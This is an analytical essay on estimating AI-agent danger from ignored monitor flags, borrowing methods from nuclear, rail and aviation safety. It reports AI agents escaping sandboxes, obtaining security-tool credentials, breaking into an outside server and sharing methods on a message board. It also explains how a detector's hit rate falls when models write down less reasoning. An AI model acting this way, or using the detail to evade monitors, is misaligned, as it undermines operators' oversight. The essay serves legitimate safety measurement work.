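Only the number of dangerous events describes what the agents did. Suppose 100 dangerous events happen every quarter in 2 million agent-hours, and the company monitors half of those hours. The detector flags 24 of the 50 events in the monitored half, and staff act on 12 of the flags, leaving 12 ignored warnings. The example leaves out false alarms. In each row below, one thing changes and the agents remain equally dangerous.

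| Change | Events in monitored hours | Flagged | Ignored | Ignored per million monitored hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| An engineer lowers the threshold | 50 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| A new model writes down less of its reasoning | 50 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| The company monitors all agent-hours | 100 | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| Staff act on three quarters of flags | 50 | 24 | 6 | 6 |

Dividing by monitored hours corrects for wider monitoring if the newly monitored work is as dangerous as the rest, but it doesn't correct for the other changes. The most worrying comparison is between the new model and the better response by staff, since both cut the count from 12 to 6. The better response is a real improvement, but with the new model the company no longer detects a quarter of the dangers in its monitored hours. This is a practical concern because AISI has found evidence that newer models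 need to write down less of their reasoning.

Better record-keeping can create false trends too. According to RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* (2026), the recording of SPAD causes has improved substantially, reaching 95 percent of SPADs between April 2021 and October 2025. Suppose an earlier set of records gave a cause for only half of the SPADs. The number recorded as caused by distraction could almost double between the two sets, even if drivers were as attentive as before. An AI company that starts filling in reason codes more carefully will have the same problem.

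### Rerunning a frozen detector

The best remedy is to use the same detector for every period. The company stores a random sample of sessions from each quarter, including sessions that no detector monitored at the time. It then runs one detector, with a fixed version and threshold, over all the samples and compares the share of sessions flagged in each quarter. Changes to the live threshold, wider monitoring and faster staff responses then don't affect the comparison. OpenAI did something similar when it scored stored training runs after the July incident.

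A frozen detector is only as constant as the behaviour it reads. Suppose it catches 90 percent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. The share of sessions that are dangerous is then:

dangerous share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If 1 percent of sessions are dangerous, the detector flags 1.89 percent, and the formula correctly returns 1 percent. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning and the hit rate drops to 45 percent, the detector flags 1.44 percent. Anyone still using the old hit rate would calculate that the share of dangerous sessions had fallen to 0.49 percent, when it was still 1 percent.

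A small drift in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate even more when the danger is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is dangerous and the false-alarm rate rises from 1 to 1.1 percent, perhaps because agents have started using a new tool that triggers the detector. The formula would then give about 12 dangerous sessions in 10,000, an error large enough to hide any real trend.

People therefore have to check the frozen detector's work in every period. Reviewers can read a random sample of the flagged sessions to see how many contain real dangers, which corrects for most of the drift in false alarms. Checking the hit rate is harder, because reviewers would have to find dangers that the detector missed. The company can estimate it roughly by planting known attacks in copies of each new model's sessions and counting how many the detector catches, though planted attacks may be easier to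 spot than real ones.

A second frozen detector that reads only actions would help with models that write down less of their reasoning, since an agent can't scan a network without sending traffic. If flags from reasoning fall while flags from actions stay level, it is more likely that the model is writing less than that it has become safer. The second detector won't work for dangers that are mainly intentions, such as an agent's plan to cheat before it has done anything unusual.

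A frozen detector also goes out of date, because it can't recognise kinds of misbehaviour discovered after it was built. When a better detector is available, the company should use it to start a new series from the oldest sample, and keep the old one running for a while to see where the two series differ.

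## Errors in estimating accident rates from ignored warnings

Managers and regulators usually most want to know how often accidents will happen, but event scores and trends don't show this. A log of ignored warnings seems useful for estimating this rate, since it may hold thousands of warnings even if the company has never had an accident. Six common errors can distort the estimate, some by a factor of ten or more. The AI figures in the examples are invented.

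### Adding up event scores

One way to estimate the number of accidents is to score each ignored warning by its chance of ending in one and add the scores, so 100 warnings with a 0.01 chance each give an estimate of one accident. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) used this method for American reactors in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, identified 169 precursors, and estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Published risk studies of individual plants averaged about 0.3 cases over the same number of reactor-years.

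The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the estimate was 30 times too high. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, the NRC's assessment of the dispute, Minogue (1983) explains that the institute apparently got this figure by leaving out Three Mile Island and comparing the two sides' totals for the remaining events. The institute also gave operators and backup equipment much more credit, so that the Browns Ferry fire scored 0.0036 instead of 0.39. When the NRC compared the two sets of numbers in three more careful ways, they differed by a factor of only four to seven.

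Both sides' estimates depended on very few events. The American plants had run for 432 reactor-years, so the Three Mile Island accident alone contributed 1/432, or 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, about half of the upper estimate. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco contributed most of the rest. Without these three events, the NRC's figure fell to about 0.5 per 1,000, which Minogue considered consistent with the plant studies. He left them out because he assumed that plants had since fixed the faults that caused them. That is reasonable in a forecast, but an estimate of the 1970s rate has to include them.

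A single score could also be badly wrong. The owner of the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. The analysts agreed and lowered one event's score from 0.018 to 0.00012.

Even if every score is correct, the total can be too high because it counts the same danger more than once. In the earlier event tree for an agent's attempt to leave its sandbox, the network block fails with probability 0.1, the outside defences with probability 0.2, and the later alerts come too late with probability 0.5. In 1,000 such attempts, the average results would be:

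| What happened | Attempts | Score of each | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stayed inside | 900 | 0.01 | 9 |
| It got out but could not break in | 80 | 0.1 | 8 |
| It broke in, and staff stopped it | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| It stole data | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | | **32** |

The scores add up to 32, although there were 10 thefts, because they count the block's failures twice. The score for each of the 900 attempts in which the block held includes the chance that it might have failed, and the scores for the 100 attempts in which it did fail count that failure again in full. This double counting comes from the NRC's failure memory approach, which works well for ranking events but inflates their total.

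The remedy is to choose one stage of the sequence in advance, count the events that reached it, and multiply by the probability that every later safeguard fails. The analyst could use all 1,000 attempts (1,000 × 0.01), the 100 escapes (100 × 0.1) or the 20 break-ins (20 × 0.5). Each gives 10 expected accidents. NRC staff proposed something similar in the 1980s, splitting each sequence into the part that had happened and the part that had not. Minogue points out that the analyst must choose the split before seeing the data, or the result will be biased. The analyst should also leave out scores for degraded conditions, such as a monitor switched off for a month, because the log already includes the attempts they cover.

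According to the 1982 report, double counting might have made its estimate up to three times too high, and some NRC staff thought the error was larger. In 1990, Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh examined how near misses should change a risk estimate. Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens jointly, and Bier and Lee Abramson separately, proposed alternatives to the plain sum. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared all of these methods on events from 1990 to 1993. It could not show which was most accurate, because nobody knows the true rate. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, avoided this problem by testing several estimators on simulated data.

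Minogue considered the ranking of events the most reliable product of the programme and the core damage rate the least reliable, because the rate is furthest from anything observed. Sattison (2004) writes in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the reports for 1984 to 1986 gave no average rate. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without severe core damage, whereas even the lower rate of 1.7 per 1,000 implies about seven cases. The estimate would therefore have been a poor forecast, though it may still have been right for the 1970s, since plants changed a great deal after Three Mile Island.

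### Treating barriers as independent

The score of 0.01 is correct only if 0.2 and 0.5 are the chances of failure after the earlier barriers have already failed. A company is more likely to have tested each barrier separately. Agents that get past the network block are probably more capable or persistent than average, and some may have found a password that works elsewhere too. Suppose that against these agents the outside defences fail 60 percent of the time and the later alerts come too late 80 percent of the time:

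0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048

The risk is nearly five times as high, although every separate test was accurate.

Shared weaknesses matter most when barriers are good. Suppose two barriers each fail with probability p, and a share b of those failures comes from a cause that disables both at once. The beta-factor model, a standard shortcut in nuclear risk analysis, gives:

probability that both fail ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)²

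If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the results are:

| Each barrier fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, with shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Assuming that barriers fail independently understates the risk by slightly less than half for the weakest barriers and by a factor of 100 for the strongest. A very low estimate, such as "one in a million", therefore deserves the most suspicion when someone has reached it by multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities.

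Minogue attributed much of the gap between the precursor estimates and those from reactor plant studies to linked failures that the plant studies' models could not represent. In AI systems, agents that obtain credentials for a security monitoring tool, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could weaken several barriers at once. Two monitors built on the same language model may also miss the same attack.

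Precursor records can reveal such links. The National Academy of Engineering notes that linked failures will appear together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose the network block fails in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and the outside defences fail in 20 percent of ordinary tests. If the failures were independent, we would expect both to fail in 20 attempts. If the log shows 60, the right failure rate to use for the defences when the network block has failed is 60 percent.

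Most companies will have too few joint failures for that check. They can instead test each later barrier from the state an agent would be in after getting past the earlier ones, for example by giving testers the stolen password at the start. They should also list everything the barriers share, such as servers, passwords, staff and underlying models. If the links remain unknown, companies can still set an upper limit on the risk, because all the barriers can't fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. In the example, that limit is 0.1, so a report should give a range from 0.01 to 0.1. The true risk would be below 0.01 only if getting past one barrier made an agent less likely to get past the next, which seems very unlikely here.

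### Learning only from the warnings people ignored

Suppose a detector raises 1,000 flags, and 200 of them concern real dangers. Staff act on 150 of those 200 and on 50 of the 800 harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acted on** | 150 | 50 | 200 | 75% |
| **Ignored** | 50 | 750 | 800 | 6.25% |
| **All** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

Someone who studied only the ignored flags would conclude that the detector is correct about one time in 16, when it is correct one time in five. They might then raise the threshold and lose real warnings. The error grows as staff get better at recognizing real dangers. If staff acted on 190 of the dangerous flags and the same 50 harmless ones, the detector would look almost useless, because only 1.3 percent of the ignored flags would concern real dangers.

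Including the flags that staff acted on corrects the estimate of the detector's accuracy, but it doesn't reveal how many accidents staff prevented, because nobody can observe what an agent would have done if it hadn't been paused. Suppose that 5 of the 50 dangers that staff ignored ended in harm, a rate of 10 percent. At that rate, the 150 they acted on would have caused 15 accidents. But staff presumably acted on the worst cases. If 40 percent of those would have ended in harm, staff prevented 60 accidents, and the log would be the same in either case.

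Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court finds out whether a defendant will commit another crime only if the judge releases them, so the records leave out the people judges thought most dangerous. A program trained or tested on those records may perform quite differently on defendants who were not released.

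*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have removed the care that made these patients look safe. An AI company could make the same mistake if it decided that a type of flag is harmless because harm never follows it, when staff are preventing the harm by always acting on the flag.

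Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested using differences in leniency among decision-makers. The company would assign flags to reviewers at random, so that each gets a similar mix. Suppose a strict reviewer acts on 200 of 1,000 flags, and 5 of the remaining 800 end in harm. A lenient reviewer acts on only 100 of another 1,000, and 15 of the remaining 900 end in harm. The lenient reviewer ignored 100 more flags and had 10 more harmful outcomes, so about 10 percent of the flags that only the strict reviewer would act on would have led to harm if ignored. This works only if both reviewers consider roughly the same flags serious. It also doesn't estimate the harm that would have come from ignoring the worst 100 flags in each set, which both reviewers would act on.

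A company can learn what the most serious flags might have led to by letting the agent continue inside a sealed copy of the system, as in the replays used to score a single event. It could also leave a random share of flags unanswered in test environments where nothing real is at stake. It shouldn't ignore flags about users who might hurt themselves or someone else, because protecting people matters much more than what it would learn.

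### Assuming that near misses and accidents share causes

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. According to Tamuz, the long-standing assumption in engineering that only chance separates near accidents from accidents comes from Heinrich. Gnoni and Saleh give a more cautious premise for near-miss programmes, that near accidents and accidents share some or many causes.

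The triangle combines the claims that the ratio is roughly constant and that the events at each level have the same causes. The safety engineer Fred Manuele, one of its best-known critics, has pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because his original records are not available. A constant ratio is also implausible, since offices have many paper cuts but few explosions, while a chemical plant may have few minor injuries in the years before an explosion.

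The standard example is BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion killed 15 workers in March 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had treated falling personal injury rates as evidence that its refineries were also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates can fall because workers are taught to hold handrails, which does nothing to prevent a tower from being overfilled with petrol.

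The second claim matters more for ignored warnings, because a company hopes to prevent accidents by fixing what causes its near misses. Suppose a company has 300 near misses a year. Of these, 270 come from agents trying to install forbidden software, which never leads to an accident, and 30 come from agents finding other people's passwords, which leads to a break-in one time in 30. If the company blocks the software, its near misses fall from 300 to 30. It should still expect one break-in a year, the same as before, although anyone who trusts the triangle would expect break-ins to fall by 90 percent.

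Wright and van der Schaaf tested the second claim in *Accident versus near miss causation* (2004), using reports from British railways. They argued that earlier writers had often confused it with the claim about ratios, and so wrongly treated evidence against a fixed ratio as evidence against common causes. They sorted the causes of events into 21 types and compared events that injured or killed someone, events that only damaged property, and near misses. For 18 of the 21 types, the share of causes did not differ significantly between the three groups.

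This is decent support for common causes on the railway, but not proof. If the groups were the same, about one of the 21 comparisons should have been significant by chance, and the chance of three or more is about 8 percent if the comparisons are independent. A comparison can also miss a real difference when there are few accidents. Suppose a cause accounts for 20 percent of near misses and 50 percent of accidents. With 10 accidents, the usual test would miss this difference about 38 percent of the time, and an AI company will probably have fewer than 10 accidents to study.

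The result may not carry over to AI. A train that passes a red signal by 5 metres and one that passes it by 500 are on the same path to a collision, but ignored warnings at an AI company may concern self-harm, stolen passwords and cheating on tests, which probably have little in common. The best available remedy is to count near misses separately for each kind of accident, and to include one only if someone can write down the steps that would lead from it to that accident. If the company later has an accident, reviewers should check whether its causes had appeared in the near misses counted for that kind of accident, because if they had not, the company was counting the wrong events.

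### Reading safety into a record without accidents

A team that has ignored 300 warnings without harm could still face an accident risk of about 1 percent per ignored warning, even though it may reasonably feel that ignoring them is safe. At that risk, the team would have a 5 percent chance of getting through all 300 without an accident (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the 95 percent upper bound on the risk is about 1 percent. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised a shortcut for this bound, which is roughly 3/n after n trials without an accident.

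If each ignored warning carried a 1 percent risk of an accident, a company that ignores 10,000 warnings a quarter would expect 100 accidents a quarter. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke up in January 1986. By the exact version of the formula, those 24 successes were compatible with a risk as high as 12 percent per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers had put the risk at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights.

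An upper bound ignores anything the company knew beforehand. Bayesian methods combine earlier beliefs with the record, and the gamma-Poisson model is the usual choice for rare events. The analyst describes the initial belief with two numbers, a and b, which work like a accidents in b earlier warnings. After k accidents in n further warnings, the estimate is:

estimated accidents per warning = (a + k) / (b + n)

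Suppose the analyst initially expects one accident per 100 ignored warnings but isn't confident, and sets a = 0.5 and b = 50. After 300 warnings and no accidents, the estimate is 0.5/350, or about 0.0014, with a 95 percent upper bound of 0.0055. A colleague with the same expectation but more confidence, who sets a = 1 and b = 100, gets 1/400, or 0.0025, with an upper bound of 0.0075. Both estimates are well below the original 0.01, but the second is about 1.75 times the first, because after only 300 warnings without an accident the estimate still depends heavily on the analyst's initial assumptions.

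The count k includes only accidents that happened, so it is zero even if some of the 300 warnings came close to one. Entering the warnings' scores instead, so that 300 warnings scoring 0.01 count as three accidents, treats a model's output as observed data. Suppose the company ignores 30,000 warnings that each score 0.01, and none leads to an accident. Entering the scores gives k = 300 and an estimate of 300.5/30,050, or 0.01, with a margin of error of about 11 percent either way. But with no accidents in 30,000 warnings, the risk is probably below 0.0001. The scores were about 100 times too high, and entering more of them would narrow the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

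Near misses do contain real observations, namely which barriers failed and which held. The right way to use them is to update each barrier separately. Suppose the 300 warnings all concerned escape attempts. The network block failed in 30, the outside defences then failed in 6 of those 30, and staff stopped all 6 break-ins in time. A common way to avoid an estimate of exactly zero is to add half a failure and half a success to each barrier's record:

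(30.5/301) × (6.5/31) × (0.5/7) ≈ 0.0015

This is close to the first analyst's 0.0014, but it also shows where data is scarce, since the last figure comes from only six break-ins. If the company ran 50 drills and staff were too late in 15 of them, the last fraction would become 15.5/57 and the estimate would rise to about 0.006, four times as high. The company could not have made that correction from the accident record. The drills would have to resemble real break-ins, though, and the later barriers' figures must again come from cases in which the earlier ones had failed.

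*Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (Yang, Khan and Lye, 2013) applies a more elaborate method to oil spills. A hierarchical model uses data from similar groups, such as several sites or several types of agent, to improve the estimate for each group without treating them as identical. This would suit a company with many small teams that each have too few events to analyse alone, though the estimates would still depend on how similar the teams are.

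### Judging old flags by what happened later

People who know an outcome tend to think it was predictable. Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. On average, those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

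Experts also let outcomes affect how they judge decisions. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one. Reviewing ignored AI flags requires much the same judgement.

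Kamin and Rachlinski came closest to the case of an ignored warning in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent thought it should. Another group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57 percent of that group judged the city negligent. A third group received the same facts and an explicit instruction to guard against hindsight, but the instruction made no significant difference.

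Hindsight therefore affects estimates as well as blame. If reviewers look only at flags that preceded accidents, they will find nearly all of them alarming, and the company will overestimate how many accidents it could prevent by acting on alarming flags. Suppose 20 ignored flags preceded accidents, and reviewers who know this call 18 of them alarming. The company then mixes the 20 with 180 flags chosen at random from 18,000 that ended harmlessly, removes all records of what happened after each flag, and gives them to new reviewers who do not know which are which.

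| | Flags before accidents | Harmless flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 20 | 180 of 18,000 |
| Called alarming by blinded reviewers | 12 (60%) | 54 (30%) |
| Estimated alarming flags in total | 12 | 5,400 |

Alarming flags were twice as common before accidents, so the reviewers' judgement has some value. But the company would have had to act on 5,412 flags to catch 12 of the 20 accidents, or about 450 flags for each accident caught. That may be worthwhile if acting means pausing an agent for ten minutes, but it almost certainly isn't if acting means reporting a user to the police. The company could not have reached either conclusion from the 18 alarming flags alone.

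Disguising names and dates helps keep reviewers blind in lesser-known cases, but almost anyone who works in AI would recognise the July 2026 incident from a description of agents sharing a package server. A language model used as a reviewer may also have been trained on news of the case. A model trained before the incident would at least have no information about how it ended.

Blinding also removes details that only the investigation uncovered, and investigators need some of these to work out what caused the accident. The company should therefore use blinded reviews to estimate how good its warnings were, but let investigators see everything.

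### Forecasting rare events from milder ones

Extreme-value theory uses the severity of the worst events and how quickly severe events become rarer, whereas all the methods so far count events or multiply probabilities. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to predict floods larger than any on record. Songchitruksa and Tarko applied it to road junctions in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006). They measured the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another crossing it. A gap of zero is a collision, so they could use the pattern of the shortest gaps to estimate how often collisions should happen, even if the cameras recorded none.

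Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Developers may test a model on a few thousand prompts, but after release it may receive billions, and some of those may be much more likely to produce a dangerous answer than anything in the test. The researchers estimated, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model would behave in a particular harmful way. This number can be tiny but still measurable, for example from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of a harmful answer. They then converted p into a score:

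score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line predicts the worst prompt in a much larger set. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. On the straight line, it shrinks by a third again with every tenfold increase:

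| Prompts | Exponent | Chance of harmful behaviour for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the average prompt's chance of producing one. According to the forecast, a release to many users would probably include prompts with a real risk of harmful answers. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts and found they could predict risks for sets up to 1,000 times the size of the test. The behaviours they forecast included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power.

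The forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the line. In the example, someone could instead assume that the exponent drops by 3 each time, which fits the first two rows equally well but predicts a chance of 1 in 1,000 at 10,000 prompts and near certainty at 100,000. Two rows aren't enough to tell which assumption is right, so the method needs many prompts near the extreme, and it becomes less reliable the further it extrapolates.

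It also assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts. This assumption fails when users deliberately look for ways around the safeguards. It also fails when the model is new, so each new model needs a new test. A related assumption, that each attempt is independent of the others, fails when agents learn from one another, as they did on OpenAI's message board.

For ignored warnings, the main obstacle is finding the right quantity to measure. A detector's score is usually unsuitable because it may stop rising at 0.99 however dangerous the session is, and extending the pattern of scores would only predict future scores, not accidents. A measure closer to the road engineers' time gap would work better, such as how many more minutes an agent needed to finish copying data when staff stopped it, since zero minutes would be the accident. Before relying on such a forecast, a company could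 fit the line to its first 10,000 sessions and check how well it predicts the worst cases in the next million.

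## Turning findings into changes: human reactions, protection for reporters and reporting law

An accurate estimate of danger won't change much if its recipients have stopped worrying, and an earlier warning that wasn't followed by harm gives them a reason to stop. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this effect in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people read about a manager who had cut corners while preparing an unmanned spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third avoided failure from a design problem only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near-miss as after the success, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three versions.

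In another experiment, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and chose between driving through a forecast dust storm and waiting. Everyone received the same figure for the chance that the storm would wreck the wheels. Among those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, about 75 percent chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of those without that information. The first group found the same odds less alarming.

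A harmless outcome is some evidence of safety, so it can justify a small change of mind, but it didn't here because the participants already had the probability. The effect also depends on how people describe the event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. An AI company could use this by listing, next to each ignored flag, the barriers that would still have had to fail before harm occurred. Writing "no harm, one barrier left" instead of just "no harm" would be equally accurate and probably much less reassuring.

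### Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the same drift in a whole organisation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings at all, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found one partly eroded. They calculated how much erosion a ring could survive, found that the damage was well below that limit, and accepted it.

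More damage followed, and each time the engineers extended what they considered acceptable. In April 1985 a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and the backup ring eroded too. NASA managers then imposed a formal restriction on launches, but waived it for every later flight. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She argues that the managers followed the rules, wrote everything down and held the required reviews, and she rejects the popular account that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Her account suggests that a better log may not be enough.

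On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's own managers overruled them. The discussion of temperature concentrated on the flights with damaged rings, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights:

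| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.3 percent chance that all four cold flights were among the seven damaged ones. The commission drew the line between cold and warm flights after the accident, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, but Challenger launched at a temperature far below any in the table.

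An AI company could drift in the same way if reviewers close each flag because earlier ones like it proved harmless. One safeguard is to set the limit in advance and require someone outside the team to approve any change to it. The company should also log each exception with an expiry date. Six waivers in a row would then look like a decision to abandon the limit, and someone would have to defend that decision.

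### Why people may prefer not to keep records

A log of ignored warnings also identifies the people who ignored them. If a reviewer closed 400 flags correctly and one incorrectly, an investigator may care only about the mistake, and hindsight will make it look worse. A reviewer's natural defence is to escalate everything, which moves the blame to someone else and makes the useful flags harder to find. Reviewers could also stop writing down their reasons.

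Companies have a similar worry about lawsuits, because a log can prove that they knew of a danger. The complaint in the Raine case uses OpenAI's alleged flags this way. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* treats this legal exposure as a reason developers withhold information. A court may treat a failure to monitor as negligence, but a company that doesn't monitor also has fewer damaging documents to hand over.

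Targets can damage reporting as much as lawyers can. In 2011 an RSSB review found that Network Rail and its contractors had failed to report between 500 and 600 injuries over about five years. The review blamed pressure to meet safety targets, among other things, and contractors feared losing work if their figures looked bad. An AI team with a target for fewer ignored warnings could meet it by raising the detector's threshold or by recording trivial responses as protective actions. A target for closing flags quickly would reward people for closing them unread. It is safer to set targets for measures such as the share of severe flags that a second person has checked, and to set none for the number of ignored warnings.

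### Protection for people who report

In December 1974, American aviation learned the danger of keeping warnings private when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

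The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the following year. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. This protection applies only if the violation was accidental and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot had no other recent violation.

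Britain's confidential rail scheme, CIRAS, began in Scotland in 1996, and the government extended it across the network after the Ladbroke Grove crash. A worker reports a concern to CIRAS, which raises it with the company without naming the worker and passes back the reply. Unlike the NASA scheme, CIRAS gets an answer from someone who can fix the problem. It offers less protection in a small team, where a manager may easily guess who complained. This would be a problem at an AI company where only five people monitor a particular set of agents.

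Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send reports and analyses of errors to a registered patient safety organisation, and in most cases a patient who sues cannot obtain that material or use it in court. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other documents that the hospital keeps for ordinary purposes.

One objection is that secrecy also protects bad hospitals, and courts have had to decide how far that secrecy extends. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a family whose relative had suffered a severe brain injury asked for the hospital's incident reports. The hospital argued that the federal act protected the reports, but Florida's Supreme Court ordered their release, partly because state law already required the hospital to keep such reports.

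The act's division between original records and later analysis would suit AI. Courts and regulators could still obtain the log of flags, scores, times and decisions, while the company's later discussion of what went wrong would be protected. Companies would still be somewhat nervous about keeping the log, which is a real drawback. Protecting the log too would be worse, because a family like the Raines could then never learn whether a system had flagged their son's messages.

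AI flags also create a need to protect reviewers. A pilot chooses whether to report a mistake, so the aviation scheme has to encourage reporting. Software automatically records an ignored flag and the reviewer's name. A company could replace that name with a code, let only investigators see the key, and promise not to punish honest misjudgements. Confidential reporting is still necessary for things that people notice but detectors miss, such as the message board that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026.

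Several proposals would give AI companies similar protection. IAPS suggests safe harbours, which shield a company from liability for what it reports in good faith. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends piloting them. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a White House task force recommended in November that federal agencies limit liability for 12 months for AI companies that report serious incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, instead describes talks on 12 November about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The two accounts leave it unclear who would get relief. In any case, advice to federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits.

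### What the law required in December 2026

Most reporting laws do not cover an ignored warning that caused no harm.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Is an ignored warning without harm reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Probably not |
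| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only if a model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents as California | 72 hours, from the start of 2027 | As in California |
| White House statement, 9 October 2026 | "Incidents", which it does not define | Immediately | Unclear |
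| US federal guidance, 16 October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Often, if the danger was real |
| Canada | No general duty to report AI incidents appears to exist | None | No |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other cases (Sidhu et al.). The article applies to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those until 2027 and 2028, so it may have little practical effect before then.

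Article 55 is more relevant to companies like OpenAI. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and that the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because the Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm such as death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. If a break-in at another company is a borderline case, an ignored alert that led to no harm is almost certainly outside the definition.

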